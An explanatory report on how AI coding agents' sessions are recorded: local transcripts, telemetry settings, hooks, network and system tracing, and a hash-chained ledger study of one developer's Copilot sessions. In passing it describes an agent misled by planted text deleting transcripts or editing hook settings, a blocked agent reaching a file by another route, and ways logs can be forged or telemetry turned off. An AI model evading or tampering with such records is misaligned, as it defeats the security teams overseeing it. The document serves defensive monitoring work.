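# Recording what AI coding agents read, write and send: session logs, hooks, network and system monitoring

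## How a coding agent session works and where it can be recorded

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code and runs commands for a developer. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two common examples. The files and commands are on the developer's machine, but the model usually runs on the servers of another company, the provider, so the agent has to send the provider much of what it finds. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 per cent of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted coding agents to some extent in 2025, the year in which most of these products appeared.

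A security team worried about a password needs to know whether an agent read it, whether it left the machine and who now has a copy. Several kinds of record can help answer these questions, from log files that the agent program writes to operating system traces. Some recording methods don't interfere with the agent's work but reveal an exposure only after it happens. Others intercept the agent's actions, so they can prevent an exposure but can also delay or break the work.

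### The loop

Robbes and colleagues define an agent as a language model that runs in a loop towards a goal and has access to tools. The cycle is much the same in Codex, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes apart, and in Claude Code, for which Anthropic documents it:

1. The developer types a task. The agent program combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to the provider as a request.
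2. The model's reply contains either a final answer or one or more tool calls. A tool call is one action that the model requests, such as reading a file or running a shell command.
3. The agent program carries out the action, sometimes after asking the developer for permission, and collects the text that the action returns, the tool output.
4. The program appends the tool output to the conversation and sends the next request. The cycle repeats until a reply arrives with no tool call in it.

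The model itself never touches the developer's disk. The agent program does, and the model receives only the text that the program passes on.

Coding agents send some text from the user's machine before they run any tool. Bolin shows that Codex's first request includes the working directory, the name of the user's shell, and instructions gathered from several places. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and the beginning of its own notes file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. If someone pasted a password into CLAUDE.md, Claude Code would send it to the provider in every session.

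"Turn" is a poor unit for measuring a session because sources define it differently. Bolin uses it for everything between the developer's message and the agent's final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the cycle, so a small repair (run the tests; read two files; edit one and rerun the tests; report) takes four turns. Counting requests is safer, because they are what leaves the machine.

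### An example session

This report uses one invented session as an example throughout. A developer asks an agent to fix a failing database migration (a script that changes the structure of a database). The project contains three secrets (values that grant access, such as passwords, API keys or private keys).

1. The agent opens `settings.py` with its read tool. The file holds a test API key.
2. The agent runs `migrate.py`. The script opens `.env`, a file of configuration values, which holds a database URL with a password in it and also a payment key.
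3. The script fails and prints the database URL, but not the payment key.
4. The agent repeats the URL in its closing summary.

The API key and the password reached the provider. Sensitive data counts as exposed when it reaches the provider, not when it is only read on the local machine. The script also read the payment key, but that key was not exposed because no request included it.

### How often one tool output travels

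Suppose the session takes 25 requests and the model's reply to request 5 contains the call to run `migrate.py`. The agent program first sends the error message, including the password, in request 6. Whether it sends the message again depends on how it communicates with the provider.

In the older, simpler arrangement, the provider's interface is stateless, so the client sends the full conversation with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. The password therefore travels 20 times, in requests 6 to 25. In general, if the model makes a tool call in response to request *k* in a session of *n* requests, the call's output travels *n* − *k* times. The API key from `settings.py` entered the conversation earlier, so it travels more often. If the developer asks a follow-up question, request 26 carries the password twice, once in the error message and once in the agent's summary.

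The total amount of text sent grows with the square of the session's length, as Bolin acknowledges for Codex. If every request adds the same amount of text *a* and resends all earlier text, then *n* requests carry *a*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2. For 25 requests that is 325*a*, compared with 25*a* if each piece were sent only once. Prompt caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of a conversation, saves computing time but does not by itself reduce the data sent over the network.

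The repetition can end early if the agent compacts the conversation, replacing the history with something shorter. It does this when the conversation fills the model's context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Claude Code writes a summary that keeps the developer's requests and key code snippets, according to Anthropic. The summary may or may not include a database URL. Codex calls an OpenAI service that returns a shortened list. Bolin notes that this list includes an encrypted item, so someone reading the client's records can't tell whether the password is still there.

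The figure of 20 no longer applies to much of Codex's traffic. In January 2026, Bolin wrote that Codex re-sent everything, partly to support customers whose contracts forbid storage. By April, *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reported that Codex had moved most of its traffic to a persistent connection. On that connection, the client sends only the new items and a reference to the previous response. The server keeps the earlier conversation in memory and does not write it to disk, according to OpenAI's developer guide. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes the same arrangement for the company's models. Anthropic released a comparable feature, message threads, in beta on 2 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

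With incremental sending, the password normally crosses the network once, though it remains part of the model's input for every later reply until compaction. A recorder that misses request 6 also misses the error message, unless the server loses its copy of the conversation and the client has to send it again. If the client instead resends the history with every request, one request captured late in the session contains the whole history since the last compaction.

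### Opened, in context, sent, stored

"The agent read the `.env` file" is an ambiguous sentence. It may mean that some process on the machine opened the file, or that the file's content entered the model's context, the conversation that the agent program assembles for the model. It may mean that a request carried the content to the provider. And people often take it to imply that a copy now exists somewhere, which is a further fact again. The three secrets of the example come out differently:

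| Secret | Opened by | In the model's context | Sent to the provider | Further copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key in `settings.py` | the agent's read tool | yes | yes | local transcript, if it keeps tool output; the provider, depending on its terms |
| Password in `.env` | `migrate.py` | yes, through the error message | yes | the same, and also the agent's summary |
| Payment key in `.env` | `migrate.py` | no | no | none from this session |

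When a command reads more than it prints, as `migrate.py` does, some of the file contents it reads do not enter the model's context. Test suites, build tools and deployment scripts routinely do this.

Text that enters the context is usually sent almost immediately, in the next request. But if a developer stops the agent just after the script fails and then closes the session, the local log may contain a password that was never sent. A secret can also reach the provider without appearing in the main context, because the main agent can start subagents, helpers that have their own context and make their own requests. Anthropic points out that a subagent's tool calls stay out of the main conversation. Who receives the request also matters. Bolin writes that Codex works with any server that implements OpenAI's interface, and that server may belong to the developer's own employer.

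Whether a provider stores session data, and for how long, depends largely on its contract with the customer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's API does not retain prompts and replies by default, but the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model families require retention for 30 days. If an automated safety system flags a session, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *Data usage* lists a retention period of five years for users who let the company train models on their data and 30 days for those who do not.

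According to Anthropic, Claude Code also writes each message, tool call and result to a plain-text file on the developer's disk and keeps it for 30 days by default. Pearce, in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*, examined 556 such files on one machine and found that 45 per cent were older than 30 days, but could not say why. Pearce also notes that compaction replaces old messages with a summary in the model's context but leaves the originals on disk. When Anthropic's Compliance API, a service through which organisations retrieve records of use, captures a local Claude Code session, Anthropic stores the transcript for six years by default.

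### Six places to make a record

- The transcript is the stored record of one session, with prompts, model replies, tool calls and, in some tools, tool output.
- Telemetry consists of structured events that the agent program sends to a collector of its operator's choice.
- A hook is an external program that the agent runs at a fixed point in its work, such as before a shell command.
- On the network, an intercepting proxy can log the traffic between agent and provider, and so can a gateway, a server through which an organisation routes its requests to model providers.
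- In the operating system, a tracing tool can log which process opened which file or started which program, on Linux often by means of eBPF, a facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel.
- The provider can log the requests that it receives and the replies that it returns, and may let customers retrieve them.

None of these covers the whole example. The tool call in step 2 names `migrate.py`, so a hook that fires on tool calls has no direct sign that the script opened `.env`. SafeDep's *Gryph* presents a recorder of this type, which flags access to `.env` files and private keys by their path. It would catch an agent that opened `.env` with its read tool, but the path is missing from this call. An operating system trace of file openings does include `.env`, but an investigator could not tell from that trace alone that the password left the machine and the payment key did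 not. Readable network traffic shows which of the two left, but it contains no sign that anything accessed the payment key.

### Passive recording and intervention

Passive recording does not change, delay or stop what the agent does. A passive recorder can capture the password when the script prints it, but request 6 may carry the password off the machine a moment later. The team can still change the password once it learns of the exposure, but it cannot prevent the leak.

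An intervention takes place before any damage is done, usually through a blocking hook, whose result the agent waits for before acting. When a hook rejects a tool call, the call does not run, and the model receives the rejection in place of the output. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent blocked from opening `settings.py` with its read tool, for example, might try to print the file with a shell command.

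The example shows why it is hard to choose when to check for secrets. Blocking `migrate.py` would have prevented the password from being sent, but the agent needs to run the script to find out why it fails. A rule against reading `.env` would not have been triggered, because the agent never asked to read that file. The last chance to catch the password is after the script produces its output and before request 6 is sent. A check at that point has to recognise a password in a database URL within an error message, which is difficult for secret detectors.

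Any checking program can also crash or time out. The check fails open if the action then proceeds, which can let secrets through, and fails closed if the action stops, which halts the developer's work.

Some recorders are interventions even though nobody meant them to be. A hook that only writes a log entry still delays every action if the agent has to wait for it to finish. A gateway that only logs can stop all work when it goes down.

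### Whom the record has to withstand

A record's value depends on who could have altered it and who had reason to. SafeDep's announcement describes a case where this was briefly unclear. Claude Code had read a `.env` file and then run a short Python program while working on a public GitHub issue, where any stranger can plant instructions for an agent. A manual check showed that this was innocent, because the agent was working out whether it needed to set environment variables before calling GitHub's command-line tool. SafeDep, which publishes the recorder, concludes that coding agents leave no persistent audit trail. That is too strong for Claude Code, since SafeDep acknowledges that its transcripts can be investigated. The post makes a better complaint, that investigating them by hand does not scale over time or across a team.

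A careless agent opens more than its task requires but does nothing to hide it, so a transcript on the same disk is usually good enough. An agent misled by text it has read is harder to investigate because its actions may look just like a careless agent's. An investigator needs the text that came before those actions to tell the two apart. A misled agent may also damage the evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run. Without further restrictions, that would include deleting a transcript or editing the settings that install a hook. The sample log in SafeDep's post shows Claude Code rewriting agent instruction files in its own configuration directory, apparently during ordinary work. To protect a record from this kind of agent, it has to be sent off the machine as it is created or stored under an account that the agent cannot use.

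The developer may be the person under investigation, for instance after copying customer data into a session. A developer who administers the machine can delete transcripts, shorten their retention or remove the hooks. Records held by a collector or gateway under the organisation's control survive this, but they won't include any session the developer ran through a private account on another connection.

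Neither the agent nor the developer can alter the provider's log, which makes it valuable for checking on either. But a customer who doubts the provider can establish only what was sent, using a record kept on the customer's own side of the connection. The customer has to rely on the provider or its auditors to learn whether the provider kept a copy and whether it deleted that copy on time.

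## Claude Code: the transcript on disk and the exported telemetry

Claude Code writes a transcript of each session to the developer's disk unless someone turns this off. It can also send telemetry to an organisation's collector, but this is off by default. With default settings, the full text of a session therefore stays on the developer's laptop for about a month, and the security team's central log receives nothing.

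### The transcript file

Claude Code writes each session to its own file at `~/.claude/projects/<project>/<session-id>.jsonl`, according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*. `<project>` is the path of the working directory with hyphens in place of slashes and other punctuation. The file is in JSONL format, so each line is a separate JSON object, a set of named fields. A line can be a message, a tool call or its result, a record of a request that Claude Code sent to the model, or metadata.

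Anthropic treats the layout as internal and changes it between versions, so the detailed descriptions come from users who have read their own files. Lin's *claude session file schema* describes files from versions 2.0.60 and 2.0.61, in which each line has an identifier (`uuid`), the identifier of the line before it in the conversation (`parentUuid`), a session identifier and a timestamp. Many lines also give the working directory, the git branch and the version of Claude Code. Lin lists six types of line: `user`, `assistant`, `system`, `summary`, `file-history-snapshot` and `queue-operation`. Pearce's *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* mentions others, including `pr-link`, which ties a session to a pull request, and tells readers to expect more.

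*Claude Code Transcript Format* (2026) explains that `user` lines contain tool output as well as the developer's messages. The output is in a block of type `tool_result`, which carries the identifier of the tool call. In the example session, the database password first appears in a `user` line, although the developer never typed it. Someone who searches transcripts for secrets and attributes every match in a `user` line to the developer would get this case wrong.

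To reconstruct the leak, an investigator finds the `assistant` line with the call to run `migrate.py`, then the `user` line with the same tool call identifier, which contains the error message and the password. The next `assistant` line should have a `requestId`, an identifier the API returned with its reply. A reply that follows the error message in the chain is good evidence that request 6 delivered the message to the provider. If the file stops at the tool result, the password may never have left the machine. But a request that timed out could leave much the same record, and the provider may have received that request.

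Lines in the file do not always follow the order of the conversation. Anthropic warns that if a developer resumes one session in two terminals, the messages from both interleave in a single transcript. One model reply can also take up several lines, because Claude Code writes a line for each content block. According to Lin, `parentUuid` is empty after a compaction, so a script that follows the links backwards from the end will stop there and miss the earlier lines, which are still in the file.

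Anthropic says the transcript file keeps anything that passes through a tool, including file contents, command output and pasted text. Some of this may be in neighbouring files, since the list of what Claude Code's clean-up deletes includes tool results among a session's "companion files". Collecting the whole project directory is therefore safer than collecting the `.jsonl` file alone. The transcript can also hold the system prompt, the tool definitions and the instruction files that Claude Code loaded, such as CLAUDE.md.

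### A second copy of the secret

Claude Code does not encrypt transcripts, so only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Anthropic warns that if a tool reads a `.env` file or a command prints a credential, Claude Code writes the value to the transcript. After the example session, the transcript contains the API key from `settings.py` and the database password at least twice, in the error message and in the agent's summary. A security team can use the transcript to find the leak, but the secrets in it also make it worth stealing. The next section covers how often real transcripts contain secrets.

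Further copies are easy to make by accident. When a developer branches a session to try another approach, Claude Code copies the conversation so far into a new transcript. Before it edits a file, it saves a snapshot of the old version, so if the agent changed `settings.py`, the snapshot would also contain the API key. Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* describes how companies that build on Claude Code's software development kit can mirror transcripts to a cloud store such as S3 or a database such as Redis. The worst case is probably the `/heapdump` command, which writes the program's memory to a file. Anthropic notes that this file contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held, and that Claude Code never deletes it automatically.

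Credentials can also end up in Claude Code's settings files. When a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that allows the command, and the rule may include any password the command contained. The AI security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, and found a Claude settings file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33, or roughly one in thirteen, contained live credentials. Transcripts are less likely to be published this way because Claude Code keeps them in the home directory, outside the project that a developer publishes.

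Anthropic suggests several ways to reduce the risk. One is a permission rule that forbids the agent to read credential files, but this would not have stopped the script in the example. Another is the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY`, which stops Claude Code from writing transcripts. This prevents the local copy, but the password still goes to the provider, and there is no transcript to show that it did. Changing the password makes every existing copy useless.

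### Thirty days, more or less

The setting `cleanupPeriodDays` changes the default retention of 30 days. The minimum is 1, and Claude Code rejects 0 as invalid.

Files often stay on disk past the limit. Claude Code deletes old files in a background sweep that runs at most once per session, so nothing is deleted if nobody starts the program. The sweep may also pause if Claude Code cannot read a settings file. Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code has kept transcripts from the Claude Desktop app regardless of age, unless someone sets a separate limit or an administrator sets `cleanupPeriodDays` for the whole organisation. Any of these rules might account for some of the old transcripts that Pearce could not explain.

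Some developers would rather keep everything. Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of transcripts, called the automatic deletion "nasty" and recommended setting the retention period to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. Longer retention can also help an investigator. If a leaked credential is found in use two months after the session, a machine with the default setting will already have deleted the transcript. But longer retention also leaves more old secrets on the disk in plain text, where anyone who gets into the account can read them.

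An organisation that wants to keep transcripts for a long time without leaving secrets on laptops has to copy them somewhere better protected. Anthropic suggests a hook that archives the transcript when a session ends. This works only if the session ends normally and nobody has altered the transcript by then.

### Turning on the export

Claude Code's telemetry uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending measurements and logs from a program to a collector. Anthropic's *Monitoring* gives the environment variables that turn it on. A minimal configuration for events is:

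```
CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1
OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER=otlp
OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_PROTOCOL=http/protobuf
OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT=<address of the collector>
```

Claude Code can export three kinds of data. Metrics are running totals, such as sessions started, tokens used (the units in which models count text) and money spent. Events are individual log entries, which Claude Code sends every five seconds by default. Traces, still in beta, link each prompt to the requests and tool calls that followed it, and consist of timed entries called spans. Most security questions are about events. These are the four main ones:

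| Event | When Claude Code logs it | Main fields without content settings | What a setting can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | on each prompt | length of the prompt | the text of the prompt |
| `tool_decision` | when it, a hook or the developer allows or refuses a tool call | tool name, decision, source of the decision | the command, or the name of an external tool |
| `tool_result` | when a tool finishes | tool name, success or failure, duration, size of input and output, error category | the command, file path and other arguments, and the full error message |
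| `api_request` | on each request to the model | model, token counts, estimated cost, duration, request identifier | names of custom agents and tools |

The exported events share identifiers with the transcript. The `tool_use_id` of a `tool_result` event matches the tool call on disk, and the request identifier of an `api_request` event matches the `requestId` on the model's reply. An investigator can trace an unusual event in the central log to the matching line of the transcript on the laptop, if the transcript still exists. Anthropic cautions that any release can break these links.

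Claude Code also logs other events that might explain an incident, including when a developer switches to a mode that skips permission prompts and when Claude Code connects to an external tool server. It logs each compaction with the approximate size of the conversation before and after. In the example, a compaction event after request 6 would give the earliest time the password might have dropped out of the model's context.

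When the source field of a `tool_decision` event is `config`, the decision may have come from a rule in the developer's own settings, a company policy, the current permission mode or an approval from earlier in the session. The event does not indicate which, so a reader can't tell from it whether a person ever looked at the command.

### Settings that add content

By default, the events contain no prompts, replies, commands or file paths. Four settings add text, and their overlaps matter for secrets.

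`OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` adds the developer's prompts. It also adds the model's replies, unless the administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` to 0. In the example, a team that wanted only the prompts but left the second variable unset would also get the agent's closing summary, which contains the database password.

`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds tool arguments to the exported events. Shell commands appear in full, but Claude Code cuts other arguments to 512 characters each and about 4,000 characters in total. The arguments of a file edit include the new text, so a short edit would put code in the log, along with any key in that code. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that events never include raw file contents or code snippets.

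`OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` adds tool output, but only to traces, and Claude Code cuts each value at 60 kilobytes by default. Anthropic's list of tools whose output the traces can include covers reading, editing and writing files, shell commands, web access and external tools, but not Claude Code's search tool. If the agent searched the project for "password" and got back lines with passwords in them, the trace would omit those lines. The trace also omits a repeated read of an unchanged file.

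Claude Code records output in the trace only for tool calls that return successfully. `ShellError` is a documented error category, so a script that crashes, as `migrate.py` does, probably counts as an error, and the trace would then lack the output that leaked the password. That output might still appear in the full error message that `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the message includes what the script printed. A team that needs this output can test this by running a failing script with a dummy password and checking what reaches the collector.

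The most complete setting, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, exports the full content of each request to the model and each reply, including the system prompt, the whole conversation so far and all tool results. Users can then check what Claude Code sent without intercepting network traffic. Claude Code always removes the model's extended thinking, the reasoning it produces before a reply, from the exported copy. Because Claude Code makes this copy itself, the copy would not show any changes a proxy made to the request on its way out.

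With the value `1`, Claude Code puts the bodies in the events and cuts each one at 60 kilobytes by default. Bodies from long sessions soon exceed this limit, and the missing part may include the newest tool output. With `file:` and a directory name, Claude Code writes complete bodies to that directory and sends the collector only the path, so the organisation needs another program to collect the files. Because each body repeats the conversation, the example would leave the password in 20 request files, as well as in the file with the agent's summary. An organisation that turns this on to investigate leaks should expect the directory to hold more secrets than any other place on the machine.

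### The example session in each record

With export turned off, which is the default, the second column of this table is all there is.

| What happened | Transcript | Events without content settings | Events with tool details | Request and reply bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer asks for a fix | full text | length | length | full text |
| Agent reads `settings.py` | path and contents, with the API key | a read succeeded, and its size | adds the path | path and contents, with the API key |
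| Agent runs `migrate.py` | command and output, with the password | a shell command failed | adds the command and the error message | command and output, with the password |
| Script opens `.env` | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Agent repeats the database URL | full text, with the password | length | length | full text, with the password |

With the content settings off, events can establish that someone used an agent, when, and roughly how much. In this session, one read succeeded and one command failed, which would not lead anyone to suspect a leak. Even with tool details, a rule that flags sensitive paths would find nothing, because `settings.py` is an ordinary file name and no tool call names `.env`.

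The payment key is absent from both the transcript and the telemetry. If a team has the complete bodies of all requests, including those of subagents, this absence is useful evidence that Claude Code did not send the key to the model. It doesn't rule out that the script sent the key somewhere else, because neither record covers network connections a script makes itself.

These records don't show that `.env` was opened, so they can also mislead a team about which credentials to replace. A team relying on the transcript would replace the API key and the database password. Somebody would have to read `migrate.py` to find out what it does with the file and whether the payment key also needs replacing.

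### Fixing the settings for a whole organisation

An administrator can set all of these variables for every developer through managed settings, which take precedence over the developers' own settings files. If managed settings specify a collector, Claude Code removes any conflicting address set by a developer. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could redirect events to another collector by setting a more specific variable. Administrators can guard against this by requiring version 2.1.217 or later.

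If an administrator sets only the export address, a developer can still turn events off, because a separate variable selects the exporter. According to Anthropic, settings stored in a repository cannot turn telemetry on or choose its destination, but they can turn it off unless that variable is set in managed settings, in a settings file named on the command line or in the surrounding environment. A team that asks developers to enable the export in their personal settings could therefore lose the events from a malicious repository, which are the ones it would most want.

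When the collector receives no data, the reason is hard to determine. Nobody may have used Claude Code, or the script that supplies the login details for the collector may have failed. According to Anthropic, the collector then receives nothing until the script works again. The sessions may also have run in Anthropic's cloud, where a settings file on the developer's laptop does not apply. A simple check is to compare the sessions in the collector with the provider's bill or usage figures.

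When a developer signs in with a Claude account, each event includes the account's email address. When Claude Code uses a plain API key, or reaches the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, the events contain only a session identifier and a random installation identifier, which is stored in `~/.claude.json` and changes if that file is deleted. To link these events to a developer, the administrator has to add the developer's identity as a custom attribute.

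Once content settings are on, the collector also holds secrets, and often many more people can search it than can open one developer's laptop. Anthropic advises turning on tool details only if the collector is approved to hold content as sensitive as the session itself. For many organisations, a reasonable compromise would be to send tool details to the central log, with filters for known credential formats, and keep full text only in the local transcript. The password in the example would still go undetected until someone read the transcript.

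### Codex and Cursor

Codex keeps a similar local record, appending each session's events to a JSONL file called a rollout file (Vaughan, 2026, *Session Management in Codex CLI*). The example in *Where does claude store conversation history and session data on disk?* is in a dated folder under `~/.codex/sessions` and begins with the working directory, the Codex version and the instructions given to the model. Codex also keeps a small SQLite database of its sessions, with their times, working directories, git branches, token counts and first user messages. An investigator can query it to find every session in a given repository without opening the transcripts. But if a developer pastes a password into the first message, the database will contain it too.

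Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offers companies an audit log of administrative events such as sign-ins and changes to team membership or settings. The log can help show who had access to the agent and who loosened a restriction, but it does not replace a transcript of what the agent read or ran.

A log that an application writes about itself is complete only if the application records everything it does. Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log, for example, missed some of the assistant's file accesses until Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025.

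## Reading existing transcripts: the Soei study of 45 sessions

A program can build a searchable record from the transcripts an agent already writes, without changing the agent. If the program crashes, the agent keeps running. But the program can record an action only after the agent has logged it, and it misses anything the agent doesn't log.

Several research tools work this way. *RECAP* (2026) presents an extension for the code editor VS Code that watches the folder where GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, saves its conversations. When a file changes, the extension reads the whole conversation and uploads it to cloud storage after about ten seconds. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for supervising several agents at once, which queries Copilot's session database every two seconds in read-only mode. The method also scales to large studies such as *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses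 432,510 tool calls from Claude Code and Codex logs.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026), a preprint by two Intel engineers, applies this method to one developer's Copilot sessions. The prototype keeps its record on the developer's machine and leaves out the conversation text. The engineers built it mainly to find out whether agents check their own work, but they also report figures on secrets in transcripts and the overhead of a tamper-evident log.

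### From transcript line to ledger entry

Soei starts with an adapter, a small program for one agent's file format. The adapter identifies the format and its version, resumes reading where it last stopped, and translates each record into a common event format. It stores the file's identity and size so it can detect if the file is truncated or replaced. In the full design, an adapter labels events in an unfamiliar format as unknown rather than guessing. The prototype has one adapter, for Copilot's agent mode in VS Code.

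Adapters need regular upkeep. VS Code's *Legacy Local hooks reference* warns that the transcript format may change between releases. A script can also look in the wrong place. In *Avoid judging VS Code chat history from observed data alone*, mtakagishi (2026) describes a script that read only Copilot's `transcripts` folder, although VS Code keeps session titles and types in `chatSessions`. After mtakagishi added that folder, the script still listed no Codex sessions, while the editor's window displayed several. A security team with only the script's output might have concluded that nobody used Codex.

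Long lines cause another silent loss. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Session Data*, the documentation of an open-source transcript collector, a common line reader in the Go language stops at the first line longer than 64 kilobytes. A single large tool output can exceed that. SkyWalking stores the adapter's version and the transcript dialect with each file it collects, so a team that later finds a fault in an adapter can tell which files to read again.

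Soei next pairs requests with completions. Copilot writes one record when a tool call starts and another when it ends, both with the same call identifier. Soei first marks a requested change, such as a file edit, as proposed. It then changes the mark to acknowledged if the call succeeds or rejected if it fails. If no completion arrives within a set time or before the session ends, Soei counts the request as timed out.

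Of 3,548 edit requests in the study, 40 (1.1 per cent) failed or had no completion record. A recorder that logged only the start of each call would have included these edits even though they never took effect. A "rejected" call can still matter in a leak investigation. In the example session, the call to `migrate.py` fails but still exposes the database password. A timed-out call is also ambiguous, because the command may have run without its end being recorded.

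Soei then filters the event before storing it:

1. A list of permitted fields for each type of event keeps out prompts, messages, reasoning, command text and tool output.
2. A scanner looks for credential patterns in whatever strings remain and replaces each match with a label.
3. A salted hash replaces each file path. A hash function turns any input into a short fixed-length value, and the salt is a random value mixed in so that outsiders cannot hash likely file names and compare. A table for turning hashes back into paths stays on the machine, outside the ledger.

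The first step provides most of the protection because it drops whole fields without needing to recognise a secret. Khan and K S searched the finished ledger for credential patterns and found none, as one would expect in a file with so little text. Filtering first also matters because the last stage appends each event to a ledger in which every entry depends on the one before, so removing a stored secret later would break the ledger.

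### Three events in a chain

The chain rule is short. Each entry stores a hash computed from the previous entry's hash and the current event:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the event in a fixed text format, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Suppose the ledger holds three events from the example session, starting from an agreed value *h*₀:

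| Event | Stored hash |
|---|---|
| *e*₁: the agent read a file, acknowledged | *h*₁ = SHA-256(*h*₀ ‖ *e*₁) |
| *e*₂: the agent ran a command, rejected | *h*₂ = SHA-256(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) |
| *e*₃: the agent sent its closing message | *h*₃ = SHA-256(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃) |

Someone now changes "rejected" to "acknowledged" in the second event. A checker that recomputes SHA-256(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂) gets a value different from the stored *h*₂ and reports the break. The forger could replace *h*₂ with the new value, but the check would then fail at the third entry, whose hash was computed from the old *h*₂. Khan and K S tested this on their real ledger of 42,398 events by flipping one acknowledgement in the middle, and the checker detected the change.

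### What a valid chain leaves open

The forger can also recompute *h*₃. All three entries then agree with each other, and the ledger passes the check. The forgery would then show only against a copy of the original *h*₃, the head of the chain, stored where the forger cannot reach it.

Deleting entries from the end is even easier because no hash needs recomputing. If someone removes *e*₃, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design with a similar log, whose checker therefore accepts a head hash and an entry count kept elsewhere. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation stops a forger who can write to the log but lacks the key, though not an administrator who has both the key and write access.

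*aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper on an authorisation system for agents, suggests copying the head hash to storage that can't be overwritten or to a public append-only log. On a developer's laptop, a small program could send the head hash to the employer's server every few minutes. The developer could still rewrite entries added since the last copy without being detected, but not older ones. Soei stores the head hash in the ledger's own manifest, so someone who controls the developer's account could presumably rewrite both.

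Hashing a log cannot reveal events that were never recorded in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications injected into the log that an agent program keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them because the log was already false when the chain was computed, while a separate log kept outside the agent program flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another hash-chained recorder, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

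Khan and K S are less careful on this point. They present the ledger and its replay as Soei's way of establishing whether a record is "complete and untampered", but the chain addresses only tampering, and only from the time Soei reads the transcript. The study's oldest sessions date from April 2026. The developer, or an agent with shell access, could have edited those files at any time before the prototype ran, and the chain would then have preserved the edited version.

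### One developer's sessions

The corpus contains every transcript from Copilot's agent mode in VS Code that was available on the first author's workstation, 45 sessions from 23 April to 5 October 2026. The transcripts hold 102,233 records and 20,577 tool executions, all from real work, including web portals, editor extensions, documentation and test code for manufactured chips. Because all the rates in the study describe one person using one product, Khan and K S call it a pilot. They published aggregate results but not the transcripts, which are private and contain secrets, so nobody else can check the figures against them.

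The study's main result is that 224 of the 893 episodes in which the agent edited code (25.1 per cent) ended without any check after the last edit. An episode runs from one developer prompt to the next, and a check could be a test, a build or a run of the changed program. The first author inspected samples by hand to estimate how often the classification was wrong, and correcting for those errors gave 23.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17.1 to 35.7. An early version of the classification rules had given 42.1 per cent because it missed many informal checks. The prototype can detect that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as a check.

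Long sessions dominate the data. Nineteen of the 45 lasted more than 24 hours, and the longest spanned about 43 days. Some monitoring tools reload only 2 MiB (about 2.1 megabytes) of each transcript after a restart. Khan and K S report that 48.1 per cent of transcript bytes lie beyond that limit, but elsewhere they give 48.1 per cent as the share of all bytes held by the six transcripts larger than 2 MiB. If the second description is right, a tool with this limit would lose closer to 32 per cent of the total, because it would still reload 2 MiB of each of those six files. Either way, it would lose much of the longest sessions, which have the most tool calls and probably the most chances for a leak.

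The ledger took up 15.2 megabytes, 20 per cent of the transcripts' 76.1, and a laptop checked the whole chain in 0.34 seconds. The ledger is smaller because it leaves out the content, so its size can't be used to estimate the size of a log that keeps the text.

### Where the credentials were

Khan and K S also searched the raw transcripts for strings that look like credentials. Their patterns covered GitHub, AWS and Slack tokens, the header lines of private keys, and values assigned to password fields. They found matches in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions.

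The 1,326 matches far exceed the number of credentials the developer had to replace. They include 208 high-confidence token matches, but these came from only 5 distinct tokens, each matched about 42 times on average. The developer therefore had at least five credentials to replace. The remaining matches may be real passwords or placeholders such as `password = "changeme"`, and the study does not separate them. A later section covers the accuracy of such detectors.

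The matches were in these places:

| Type of record | Records with a match |
|---|---|
| Developer's prompts | 44 |
| Agent's messages | 654 |
| Tool arguments | 628 |
| Total | 1,326 |

The table has no row for tool output, and its three rows add up to the total. It would be strange if five months of file contents and command output had included no credentials. The most likely explanation is that this transcript format does not keep tool output. Khan and K S don't say so, but the only details they mention from a completed call are its identifier and whether it succeeded. The prototype also cannot determine whether a test passed, which is consistent with missing output because a test's output would normally show the result.

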